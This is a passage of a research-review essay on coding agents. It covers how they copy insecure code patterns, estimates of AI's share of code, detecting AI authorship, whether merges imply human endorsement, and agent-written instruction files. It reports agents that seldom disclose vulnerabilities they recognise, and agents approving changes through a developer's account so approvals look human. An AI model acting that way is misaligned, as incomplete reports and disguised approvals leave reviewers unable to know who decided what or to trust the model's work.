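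Sun and colleagues also asked three agents to write 96 new web applications next to finished ones that they didn't need to consult. The effect was much smaller. Compared with an empty project, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The researchers suggest that agents copy more when they have to read the surrounding code to do the job. Neighbouring applications whose weaknesses couldn't occur in the new one made little consistent difference, so the agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than become careless in general.

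Models can also reproduce bugs from their training data. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven older models on code that had a history of bugs, and 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to historical ones. Memorization might also have affected the C and C++ results, because those projects are public. But it can't easily explain the gap between the two versions, since the agents did the same task in both and only the similar code changed.

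### How far instructions reduce the copying

Sun and colleagues ran the C and C++ tasks with several different instructions. Agents copied the surrounding code even when they weren't asked to follow conventions, but telling them to follow the repository's structure and style widened the gap between secure and insecure surroundings to between 39 and 55 points. The instruction in the second stage of Zhu and colleagues' study may also have caused some of the copying there.

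Telling agents not to bring in bugs from existing code, or to follow good security practice, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. In the web applications, the warning about bugs weakened the influence of both secure and insecure neighbouring code, compared with the instruction to follow existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code altogether, without getting much better at telling which parts were safe to copy.

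After three of the agents had written vulnerable code, the researchers asked them whether it contained any bugs. On average, they identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. The agents rarely mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the problem in 11.8% of its closing messages on vulnerable code, and three of the five agents never did.

When the researchers instead asked the agents why they had written the code that way, 76.5% of the answers said it followed similar code elsewhere in the project. A model's explanation of its own work may be wrong, but this explanation fits the experiment, where changing the similar code changed the result.

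When agents copy existing code, they often write security holes that they recognise on review. Hardly any team wants a security hole, so at least some of this copying must come from something other than trying to give the team what it wants, such as a habit of keeping code consistent or a failure to check the code they use as a template.

### Whether agents discount code that other agents wrote

Zhu and colleagues varied how many examples the agents found and where, but not who had written them, so their results can't show whether agents give less weight to AI-written code than to human-written code. A direct test would give agents the same file several times, naming a person as its author in some trials and an agent in others. No such experiment seems to have been published.

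An agent can't discount AI-written code if nothing marks it as AI-written, as with Sun and colleagues' web applications. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the first drafts of the neighbouring applications, and the researchers repaired and altered them with the help of Claude Code. The agents still copied from these applications, but the study had no human-written set for comparison, so the agents might have copied even more from human code.

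*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compared how often agents succeeded at later tasks when they started from code that earlier agents had changed and when they started from the developers' own code. It didn't measure what the agents imitated. They succeeded less often with the agent-changed code, mostly because of failures already in it. In 68% of the later tasks, that code already failed tests from earlier tasks. When it still passed those tests, agents did as well with it as with the developers' code.

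Labels can influence models that judge code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), a model judging a faulty program correctly rejected it, but accepted it after the researchers added a cue that gave it authority. An agent writing code might also respond to a note about who wrote the existing files, but it is not clear whether a note saying "written by an agent" would make the agent copy them less, or have any effect.

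## How much code AI has written, and whether an agent can tell

When nothing identifies a file's author, an agent has to guess whether AI wrote it from how common AI-written code is. Suppose uninstructed agents wrote 2% of similar files and human colleagues wrote the rest. With the invented figures for the bare list, finding one would raise the probability that the team wants bare lists from 50% to 81%. If agents wrote 75% of similar files, the probability would rise only to 55%. Published estimates of AI's share of code range from 1.9% to over 80%, so they could support either result.

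### What the published shares count

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Suppose the invented company's service has 100,000 lines of code, and one month the team merges 2,000 new lines in 40 commits. A coding agent made 4 of those commits, containing 600 of the lines. AI then accounts for 10% of the month's commits, 30% of its merged lines and 0.6% of the code in production. A survey of the share of projects with any trace of an agent would give 100%, because the company has only one project.

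The gap between commits and lines is realistic. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected commits from 1,226 established open-source projects. The median commit marked as Claude Code's changed 60 lines, compared with 21 for commits with no agent marker.

Robbes and colleagues counted projects with at least one trace of an agent, such as an instruction file or a commit that credits an agent. Their lower figure covers the projects where they found a trace, and their higher one allows for projects they missed. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, used the same method on projects created after August 2025. Among those with agents' files, 73% also had commits credited to agents. If such commits reveal the same proportion of agent-using projects without agents' files, the 1,510 projects that the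 researchers found through commits alone imply a total of about 2,062 agent-using projects without those files.

At least 71.8% of the new projects had traces of agents, compared with 26.5% of the older ones when the researchers repeated that count in April 2026. They warn that their sample may exaggerate the difference because it includes only projects with at least 100 commits, and a young project may reach that number sooner with an agent's help.

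Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for commits credited to AI tools, but their percentages cover only the 315,426 projects with at least one such commit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a share of pull requests instead.

Other estimates use classifiers (programs that sort code into human-written and AI-written) or developer surveys instead of traces. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for *Who is using AI to code?*, but their data end in December 2024, before most coding agents came out, so they probably measured mainly code from chatbots and autocompletion. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) also relies on a classifier, but covers all the code that companies have in production. It cites a survey in which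 another company, DX, asked developers how much of their merged code they believed AI had written.

The highest figures come from AI companies. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Both companies sell AI coding tools and produced these figures themselves.

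| Source | Period | What it counts | AI's share | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robbes and colleagues, first study | February 2026 | 128,018 projects | 22.2–28.7% | Any trace of an agent |
| Robbes and colleagues, new projects | April 2026 | 12,794 projects | 71.8–76.2% | Any trace of an agent |
| Khosravani and Mockus | December 2025 to March 2026 | Commits, excluding ordinary bots, in projects with at least one AI-credited commit | 1.6%, rising to 6.7% | Markers in commits |
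| Horikawa and colleagues | June 2025 to August 2026 | Commits, excluding ordinary bots, in 1,226 established projects | About 6% | Markers of five agents, not including Codex |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | April to June 2026 | Submitted pull requests | 17.2% | Traceable AI use |
| Daniotti and colleagues | December 2024 | Python functions from US contributors on GitHub | 30.1% | Classifier |
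| DX, cited by Software Improvement Group | January to March 2026 | Merged code | About 30% | Developers' own estimates |
| Google, cited by *Vibe Coding* | 2026 | New code | 75% | Company's own figure |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Merged code | Over 80% | Company's own figure |
| Software Improvement Group | 2026 | All enterprise code in production | 1.9% | Classifier |

These figures can all be roughly right. Software Improvement Group points out that companies wrote most of their production code long before these tools existed. AI can therefore write a large share of new code while its share of the total stays small. Google and Anthropic presumably use AI more than most companies, and counts of traces miss agents that left none.

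A file's age is a better clue to whether AI wrote it than the overall share of AI-written code. A human almost certainly wrote a file that hasn't changed since 2019. An agent is much more likely to have written one that appeared last month in a six-month-old project with a CLAUDE.md file. In about two-fifths of the new projects with agents' files, more than 20% of commits had agents' markers.

### What markers show and what they miss

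Some agents, such as Copilot's cloud agent, commit under their own accounts. Others commit under the developer's account and add a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message such as `Co-Authored-By: Claude`.

These markers are fairly reliable when present. Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand and found that every sampled commit from a known agent account was genuine. Their searches for agents' signatures in commit messages were right 75% of the time in data up to October 2025 and 90.5% of the time in later data. Searches by author name did slightly worse in the later data, partly because some human authors are named Claude.

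A missing marker is much weaker evidence than a present one. When the researchers searched only for Claude Code's own account, they found 28,154 commits, 3.3% of the 850,157 they found when they also searched commit messages. Codex left only 843 marked commits, although a separate dataset contains 814,522 of its pull requests. Many of these pull requests end in a squash merge, which combines a pull request's commits into one and can erase the credit to the agent.

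Markers also depend on settings. Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its trailer off, as Horikawa and colleagues note. In Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, the default for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found instruction files that told agents never to sign commits. More than 40% of the projects where they found traces of agents had no traces in their commits.

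If agents make 30% of a project's commits and sign half of them, an unsigned commit still has an 18% chance of being an agent's.

Nobody knows how much unsigned agent work there is. The median commit that looked human added 10 lines in Robbes and colleagues' older projects and 29 in the new ones. The researchers consider 29 implausible for people working alone, so they suspect that agents made many of those commits. That seems likely, although new projects may also add more code per commit because there is more left to write.

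Sometimes even the people involved disagree about whether AI wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent's marker on any commit. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said AI had only provided autocompletion. A dataset that treats unmarked commits as human-written would label these commits that way, but the evidence doesn't settle who was right.

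### Git blame, comments and writing style

These markers are in the project's history rather than in its source files. An agent can use git blame to find the latest commit that changed a line and read any trailer on it, but if a person has since reformatted the file, that commit is usually the reformatting. A comment such as "generated by Claude" is next to the code, but it may remain after a person has rewritten the code below it.

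Without a marker, an agent could try to judge from the writing itself whether AI wrote a commit. Horikawa and colleagues tested this by removing the markers from commits, then training programs to tell agents' commits from the rest. Given one commit of each kind, the best program picked out the agent's about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only the code change as input, the figure was 72%.

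That is less useful than it sounds. Agents made only about 6% of the commits, so at most a third of the commits that a program flagged were known to be an agent's. Agents may have made some of the others without signing them, so the programs may have been more accurate than this suggests.

Most of the signal came from the size of the change and the length of the commit message. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) and *AgenTag* (2026) studied how to tell agents apart, and both found code changes less informative than other evidence, such as commit messages. An agent that has opened only the source file doesn't have the most useful evidence.

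A coding agent that also read the commit message might do about as well as a program trained for the task. Without special training, GPT-6 Sol, one of the models Zhu and colleagues tested, ranked commits about as accurately as the trained programs did. The trained programs struggled with unfamiliar agents. One that judged commits by their wording did barely better than chance on Claude Code's commits when it hadn't been trained on any of them.

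Daniotti and colleagues' classifier did much better, ranking an AI-written function above a human one about 96% of the time. But its task was easier, because it judged whole functions, each written entirely by a person or by a model. To make the AI-written ones, the researchers had one model describe a human-written function and another write a new function from the description. The classifier found almost no AI-written code from 2020, which suggests that it rarely misjudges older human code. It might make more mistakes on recent human code if people have started to write more like the models they use.

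Software Improvement Group identified 1.9% of code as AI-written, using a classifier that looks at features such as line length and indentation. The company says the classifier is over 95% accurate, but that figure doesn't show how often it mistakes human code for AI code. The estimate depends on this, because an error rate of even a few percent could exceed the 1.9%. The classifier also covers only Java, C# and Python, so the company thinks the true share could be higher.

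AI code is even harder to detect in files that also contain human code. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) tested two leading detectors on Python files that mixed human and AI lines. The best F1 score was 0.56 for single lines and 0.48 for larger chunks. F1 combines the share of AI code a detector finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

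### Rules and formats for recording AI's part

It would be more reliable to record AI's part when the code is written. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a policy on this. Contributors to the kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add that line, because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who submits the code must review it and take full responsibility for it. If AI helped, the contribution should also carry a tag in this form, with the names of any specialised analysis tools at the end:

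```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION
```

The policy came out with Linux 7.0. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the developer who offered to write it made no commitment to enforce it. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed dropping the requirement to name the model because he considered it free advertising with little or no useful information. According to the message that circulated his proposal, at least one maintainer removes the tags before applying changes. A missing tag is therefore weak evidence that code was written without AI, even in a project that asks for tags.

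The tag also applies to a whole contribution, so it can't show which lines AI wrote. Cursor's *Agent Trace* proposes a common format for recording AI-written code by file and line, along with the model and the related conversation. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists supporters including Cloudflare, Vercel and the team behind Google's agent Jules. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes that the format doesn't specify how to store the records. A later agent would benefit only if the earlier tools wrote such records and its own harness showed them to the model.

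### Code that a person prompted, edited or dictated

An agent could misjudge what the team wants even with a perfect record of who wrote each line. Suppose the developer at the invented company had told the first agent, "Return the tasks as a bare list, newest first." The agent would still have written every line, and the commit could carry the same trailer, even though a person chose the format.

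Code written by a person can also repeat an agent's default. Suppose a new colleague needs a list of customers, reads the agent's tasks file and types out similar code by hand. Git blame shows a person's name, no AI marker is missing, and a perfect classifier would label the code human-written, even though the bare list still comes from the first agent's default.

Editing makes this harder to sort out. If a developer renames two functions in the agent's file and corrects a database query, a line-by-line record would credit the developer with those lines and the agent with the rest. It couldn't show whether the developer chose to keep the list's format or never noticed it. Such edits seem common. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests had gone through further changes.

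To find out who chose the format, a later agent would need to know what instructions the earlier agent was given, as well as who wrote the code. Robbes and colleagues point out that the original prompt is usually missing from the repository unless someone assigned the agent a written issue, which then serves as the prompt. Codex's pull requests link to a detailed log of the agent's work, but the log is on OpenAI's servers and outsiders can't read it.

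Some newer tools save part of this information. agentdiff, for example, stores an excerpt of the prompt with the lines the agent wrote. If the excerpt includes a request for a bare list, the later agent can tell that a person chose the format. If it doesn't mention lists, the format was probably the earlier agent's default or copied from something else, though the developer may have asked for it elsewhere in the conversation.

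## Whether merging an AI-written change shows that a person endorsed it

A record of who wrote a line rarely shows who chose what it does, so a later agent might look at who merged it instead. At the invented company, a colleague approved the tasks file and merged it into the shared code. The agent might conclude that the team endorsed everything in the file, including the bare list. Endorsement here means that a person considered a particular choice and accepted it, which requires more than not objecting.

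That conclusion needs four premises:

1. A person with authority over the project accepted the change.
2. That person examined it.
3. The examination covered the choice in question.
4. Accepting the whole change implies wanting that part of it.

At the invented company the third premise fails, because the reviewer never noticed the format. In real projects, any of the four can fail.

### Whether a person accepted the change

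A GitHub approval records an account, a decision, a time and the version of the code it applies to. Coding agents often work through a developer's account, and an approval from an agent then looks the same as one from the developer. The approval may therefore not mean that the account's owner agreed to the change, though most people would read it that way.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports on merges at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company required approval from an account other than the author's before a change could enter its main branch. Excluding automatic updates of outside libraries, there were 263 merges between 3 and 16 October 2026, and all of them met this requirement. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account.

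Some of the approvals of those 71 changes still passed on decisions that Manji had made himself, and he left other decisions to agents that he had told to review critically. He kept no record of which were which, and GitHub recorded them all as ordinary approvals by the technical lead, so nobody can now tell from the records who made each decision. That problem is more general than the 27% figure, which comes from two weeks at a company with three engineers and is not much of a guide to other companies.

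An AI reviewer can also approve a change under its own name. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a project can count Copilot's approval as one of those required before a merge. The feature is in public preview and is off by default. GitHub is stricter with people who ask Copilot to write a pull request. They can approve the result, but their approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve it too.

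An AI reviewer's approval is weak evidence of what a team wants, because the reviewer usually has no more information about the team than the agent that wrote the code, and often comes from the same product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found an AI review on 248,641 of 2.83 million agent-written pull requests (8.8%). In 208,145 of the AI-reviewed pull requests, the same product had written and reviewed the change. The study didn't measure whether people also reviewed these pull requests. A model that returns bare lists by default is unlikely to comment on one when reviewing code. A reviewer from another company might not help either, since the four agents that Zhu and colleagues tested came from two companies and had the same defaults.

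The AI reviewer could catch the format if the team had written down its preference. GitHub (2026) announced in June that Copilot's reviewer now reads the AGENTS.md file at the top of a repository. But the later agent can read that file directly, and the file is better evidence of the team's preference than the merge.

### Whether anyone examined it

Most AI-written pull requests in popular open-source projects have no recorded review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted reviews on 33,596 such pull requests, all from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars.

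| Recorded review | AI-written pull requests | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| With some human participation | 5,350 | 15.9% |

People probably examined more than 15.9% of the pull requests. The researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had read and silently approved it. The developer who prompted the agent might also have read the code before opening the pull request. The figures cover rejected pull requests as well as merged ones, so they don't give the share of merges that a person examined.

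The low figure seems to depend far more on a project's reviewing habits than on who wrote the code. In projects where the researchers had both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The overall figure implies a rate of only about 10% for AI-written pull requests in the other projects. A later agent would therefore learn more from how its own project handles pull requests than from any overall average.

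A person may merge a change without examining it closely. Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026), in *AI builds, We Analyze*, studied 387 agent-written pull requests that changed build files, which control how a program is put together from its parts. Maintainers merged 238 of them (61.4%), mostly without changes and right after the automated checks had passed. Reviewers often wrote only "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). One wrote, "You are awesome! You can take my job now". Comments like these could come from a careful reviewer or from someone who had only seen that the checks passed.

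For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected by hand a sample of pull requests that had at least one human comment. Of the 364 that were merged, 288 (79.1%) showed neither feedback that led to a revision nor changes made by a reviewer. In 28 the agent revised its work after feedback, in another 28 a reviewer changed the code, and the rest were unclear. Reviewers visibly shaped 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only 1 of Codex's 167. The researchers attribute this difference partly to the projects in which people use each agent.

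One likely reason for light review is that AI writes code faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which takes its title from this problem, followed a company with a "2x" mandate over time. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) expects the problem to get worse. He argues that people end up approving agents' code because it looks right, the tests pass and proper scrutiny would take too long. He proposes that agents review routine changes, while people review risky ones and code for which a named person must be legally accountable. This is a position paper without new data, but if teams took his advice, merging a routine change would no longer suggest that a person had examined it.

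### Whether the examination covered the choice

Even people who review a change seldom read all of it. Manji asked Bashi AI's two other engineers how far they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line. One answered 4 out of 5. The other answered 3 and explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." (A diff lists the lines a change adds or removes.) This engineer's review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks their findings and decides whether to approve the change.

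Starting a review from an agent's findings may be a sensible way to find bugs, but the reviewer will then mostly look at what the agent raised. An agent with the same default as the code's author may not mention a bare list.

Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. The bare list would have passed those tests too, because there is nothing wrong with it. A reviewer would object to it only after wondering what format the team wanted.

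Reviewers seem to ask about the thinking behind a change less often when an agent wrote it, although such questions are the most likely to reveal choices that no person made. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that requests to explain the context, design or intention made up 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on blocks of human-written code, but 17% of those on AI-written code. Perhaps reviewers doubt that an agent can give a useful answer.

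The size of a change can also make it harder to judge whether the person who approved it endorsed it. At Bashi AI, one engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of several hundred characters. The engineer later approved all eight again as one combined change of 1,325 lines in 56 files. Manji points out that you can't tell from the records how closely anyone looked at the combined version.

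### Whether accepting the whole means wanting the part

A reviewer usually has to choose between merging a change now and sending it back for another round. Someone who slightly prefers wrapped lists will still merge a bare one if the format isn't worth another round to them. Their approval then shows only that they would rather have the feature now with a bare list than wait for a wrapped one. People tend to leave small details unspecified in their requests, and these are also the details least likely to be worth another round.

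An approval can hide an explicit objection. On 16 October, one of Bashi AI's engineers approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that someone fixed a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary ones, and both changes merged before the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request with the fix for one of them. An agent that saw only the merged code and the approval would have concluded that the engineer accepted the figure they had objected to.

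Build files can also contain parts that people may not want. Ghammam and Almukhtar ran a tool that looks for poor practices in these files. It found 364 new problems in 66 of the 945 files that agents had changed, including files from unmerged pull requests. The most common problem was a wildcard in place of a version number, which lets the build use different versions of an outside library at different times. If a maintainer merged one of these wildcards to get a working build, that would not mean they had decided that the project should leave its library versions open.

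Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected pull requests. Only 126 showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 were duplicates, had gone inactive or had some other process problem, and 117 had no visible reason for rejection. So a later agent that finds a closed pull request that used wrapped lists shouldn't conclude that the team dislikes wrapped lists.

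### Evidence that reviewers are stricter with AI-written code

There is also evidence that people take more care over AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 software practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written ones, 61.1% said they needed more evidence before approving. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 19.4% would block a human-written change and 43.9% would block an AI-written one. For human-written changes, 28.5% would approve only once they could reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 55.2% for AI-written changes.

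If reviewers behave like this, a merge is better evidence of examination than the bare counts of reviews suggest. Three other findings point the same way:

- Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people exchanged 11.8% more comments when they reviewed AI-written code.
- In the larger set of 9,799 pull requests from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample, maintainers had rejected 37%, so they clearly don't merge whatever arrives.
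- When reviewers did step in before a merge, they commonly dealt with missing tests, the set-up of automated checks or the project's own conventions. Some reviewers evidently do notice the kind of detail at issue here.

But the survey records what people say they do, and busy reviewers may do less. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written or human-written had no clear effect on their decisions.

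The longer conversations are also ambiguous. Only 6,519 of them involved a person reviewing AI-written code. Of these, 17.5% ended after the reviewer's opening comments with a related change to the merged code, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. Most of the others continued with an exchange with an agent, and some of these exchanges achieved little. In one case, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then said it couldn't.

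These results are consistent with the low rates of review, because Zhong and colleagues studied places where someone had left a comment, while Duma and colleagues also counted pull requests where nobody had. People may well review AI-written code strictly when they review it, but leave much of it unreviewed. The extra care that practitioners describe also goes mainly into critical cases, and a list's format is rarely critical.

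### Taking responsibility without reading

Another view is that whoever merges a change takes responsibility for it regardless of what they read, much as a person who signs a contract accepts clauses they skipped. The Linux kernel's policy makes the person who submits AI-assisted code fully responsible for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people in the same survey wanted an identifiable owner for AI-written code after it merged. It also cites a count of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, in which 118 had a policy on AI contributions and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

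This seems right as a rule about who is responsible for the code. If the bare list breaks a partner's program, the invented company can't excuse itself by saying that an agent picked the format. The rule also gives people a reason to read more carefully, which would make their approvals better evidence.

But being responsible for a choice doesn't mean preferring it. Someone who signs a contract without reading clause 14 has to honour it, but nobody would conclude that they want the same clause in their next contract. Similarly, the agent writing the projects list can tell from the reviewer's responsibility for the tasks file whom to ask about the format, but not what the reviewer would answer.

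### How much a merge adds to the estimate

The earlier calculation gave a 59% chance that the team wanted bare lists, given that an uninstructed agent had written one and nobody had objected. That result depends on the assumption that 30% of teams that wanted wrapped lists would have objected. Suppose the 30% doesn't include objections made during the review before the merge, when the team had a separate chance to object.

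How much the review adds depends on the chance that a person read the part of the change that set the format, which covers the first three premises. It also depends on the chance that a reviewer who saw the format and disliked it would have insisted on a change, which covers the fourth.

If a reviewer reads the choice 30% of the time and objects to half of the choices they read and dislike, review would catch an unwanted bare list 15% of the time and miss it 85% of the time. The list would then survive in 0.70 × 0.85, or 59.5%, of teams that wanted wrapped lists, and in every team that wanted bare ones. Starting from even odds, a surviving bare list would mean a 63% chance that the team wants bare lists.

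| Review before the merge | Chance of catching an unwanted bare list | Resulting probability that the team wants bare lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, or only by an agent with the same default | 0% | 59% |
| Reads the choice 30% of the time, objects to half of what it dislikes | 15% | 63% |
| Reads the choice 90% of the time, objects to a tenth | 9% | 61% |
| Reads the choice 90% of the time, objects to 80% | 72% | 84% |

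These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they illustrate why careful reading isn't enough. A merge by a reviewer who reads nearly everything but lets small problems pass is weaker evidence of endorsement than a merge by one who reads a third as much but objects more often.

Usually, a later agent won't know how careful the review was. Suppose people reviewed only the 15.9% of changes where Duma and colleagues saw them take part, and reviewed those as thoroughly as in the last row of the table. Knowing only that a change was merged would then raise the agent's estimate from 59% to 62%. An agent that can find out what happened in the pull request can make a much better estimate.

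### Signs of endorsement, from weakest to strongest

By their likelihood ratios, the signs an agent might find rank roughly as follows:

| Sign | Example | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge | The tasks file is in the shared code | Someone, or an agent with permission, let the whole change in |
| Approval by a person | "LGTM" | A person was willing to accept the whole change |
| Comment on the choice | "A bare list is fine here" | A person noticed the format and could live with it |
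| Human edit of the choice | A reviewer removes the wrapper | A person cared enough to change the format |
| Stated reason | "Keep it bare, the old app can't read a wrapper" | A person wants the format, and the reason shows when it would stop applying |

A human edit ranks this high only if it changed the choice itself and not just a nearby line. The order is a rough guide, because an explicit comment such as "we always return bare lists" would be stronger evidence than many edits.

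The table doesn't list instructions given to an agent during review, but they can be as good evidence of what a person wants as an edit. Duma and colleagues count comments that steer an agent separately from direct human review. Many of these comments only ask for a routine fix, such as making a failed check pass. But if a reviewer tells the agent to remove the wrapper, a person has made that choice even though the agent makes the edit. Zhong and colleagues found that 32.6% of people's opening comments on AI-written code made a suggestion without asking a question or pointing out a weakness, compared with 11.7% for human-written code. People's comments on an agent's work may therefore be unusually direct evidence of what they want.

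All of these signs are weaker if an agent produced them. At Bashi AI, agents drafted reviews that one engineer checked and posted under the engineer's own name, so a detailed comment wasn't always a person's observation. An agent's reason for its code explains at most why the agent made a choice. It becomes evidence about the team if a person supplied the reason or clearly agreed with it.

### Whether long survival adds anything

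The 59% already accounts for seven months without an objection. Another seven months without one would raise it to 67% if the team reworked the service's lists in that time and had another 30% chance of objecting to an unwanted format. If nobody opened the file, it would stay at 59%.

Two approvals from the same reviewer may reflect only one examination of the code. When someone updates a branch after an approval, a project can require the reviewer to approve it again. This happened often at Bashi AI, and one engineer described re-approving an unchanged diff as "close to zero effort".

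Later silence can also be weaker evidence than early silence, because code gets harder to change once other programs depend on it. In the code's first week, the team could have wrapped the tasks list in a few minutes. Seven months later, it would have to update the phone app too, and a developer who had disliked the bare list all along might decide to leave it. If only 5% of teams that wanted wrapped lists would still insist on the change, another seven months of silence would raise the probability only from 59% to 60%.

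The objection may also be recorded outside the code. A developer may have opened an issue titled "wrap our list responses" months ago that the team hasn't got round to. A later agent could learn more by searching the project's issues for complaints about the format than by looking at the file's age.

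## Instruction files that agents write for other agents

A coding agent usually sees a project's instruction file before it sees any complaint about bare lists that a search of the issues might find. Agents often write these files, and they take much of the content from code that a later agent would otherwise have had to interpret for itself. Yet a line such as "return lists bare" looks like much better evidence of what the team wants than merged code does, because a person seems to be telling the agent what to do.

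### How instruction files reach an agent

Several agents now read instruction files written for other companies' agents, so a file that one company's agent wrote can instruct another's. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) lists AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md among the files the Copilot coding agent supports. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md by default in projects without a CLAUDE.md.

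OpenAI's *Customization* advises developers to keep personal preferences in a file on their own machine and to use the repository's files for rules about the team and its code. An agent therefore has some reason to treat a line in the repository's file as the team's rule. Anthropic gives similar advice, but warns that Claude treats the file as context and may not follow every line. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, though, agents nearly always followed a written rule over existing code.

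A warning that nobody has checked a file may not reach the agent that uses it. Developers can leave notes for each other in CLAUDE.md as HTML comments, but Claude Code removes most of these before it loads the file into the model's context. If a developer writes in such a comment that an agent generated the rules, the model won't see the note unless it opens the file itself.

### How agents come to write them

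Developers create many instruction files by running an initialisation command. When a developer types `/init` in Claude Code, Claude analyses the codebase and writes a CLAUDE.md file with build commands, test instructions and, in Anthropic's words, "project conventions it discovers". If the file already exists, Claude suggests improvements to it. Codex also has an `/init` command.

Other rules start as corrections. Anthropic recommends adding to the file when Claude makes the same mistake twice, or when a developer has to repeat a correction from the previous session. In 2025, Claude Code had a shortcut that let the developer type an instruction after a # sign and pick a file to store it in.

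When an agent records a person's correction as a rule, the rule can be good evidence of intent because it came from a person. But the agent's wording can change what the person meant. Suppose a developer says, "Keep this list bare, because the old app can't read a wrapper." An agent might record this as "Always return lists bare." That would apply a decision about one list to every future list, and leave out the reason, which would have shown when to stop following the rule.

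Some tools add text to instruction files without anyone asking. Next.js, a framework for building websites, includes a program called `next dev` that developers run while they work. When `next dev` detects a coding agent, it adds a block of text to AGENTS.md if the block isn't already there. The block contains a warning that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training, and an instruction to read the documentation installed with the project. If a developer deletes the block, `next dev` adds it again unless the developer has turned the feature off in the project's settings. The block includes the name of the program that wrote it, so its origin is clearer than that of most generated rules.

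### From "existing lists are bare" to "return lists bare"

Suppose a developer at the invented company runs an initialisation command after the code for the tasks and projects lists has been merged. The agent reads both files and sees that the lists are bare. It could describe this as "existing lists are bare", which anyone can check against the code, or it could write "return lists bare", an order that nobody at the company gave.

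Both lines are based on the same two files, but the order also covers lists that don't exist yet, and the bare format would be a bad choice for some of them. If the company has 40,000 customers, the app will probably need to fetch them a page at a time, and a bare list has no place for a link to the next page. An agent that has read only the description might notice that the customers list may need a different format, but one that has read the order will more likely return a bare list anyway and put the link somewhere awkward.

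Common advice favours writing instructions as orders. Vaughan (2026), in *Anatomy of a Production AGENTS.md*, examines the file in Codex's own repository and praises it for being "directive, not descriptive". He likes that it tells agents to use a certain kind of statement but doesn't explain why. Anthropic recommends lines that are concrete enough to verify, and its examples include both an order to indent by two spaces and a description of where certain files are. This advice is sensible for people who know what their team wants, but an agent that has only scanned the code doesn't know, and if it follows the same advice, it will write its guesses as orders.

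The invented figures for the bare list show how much this could mislead a later agent. From the code alone, the agent puts the chance that the team wants bare lists at 59%. Suppose people write a rule for bare lists in 30% of teams that want them and in 1% of teams that want wrapped ones (perhaps to protect an old app). Suppose also that an initialisation command writes the rule whenever it finds bare lists.

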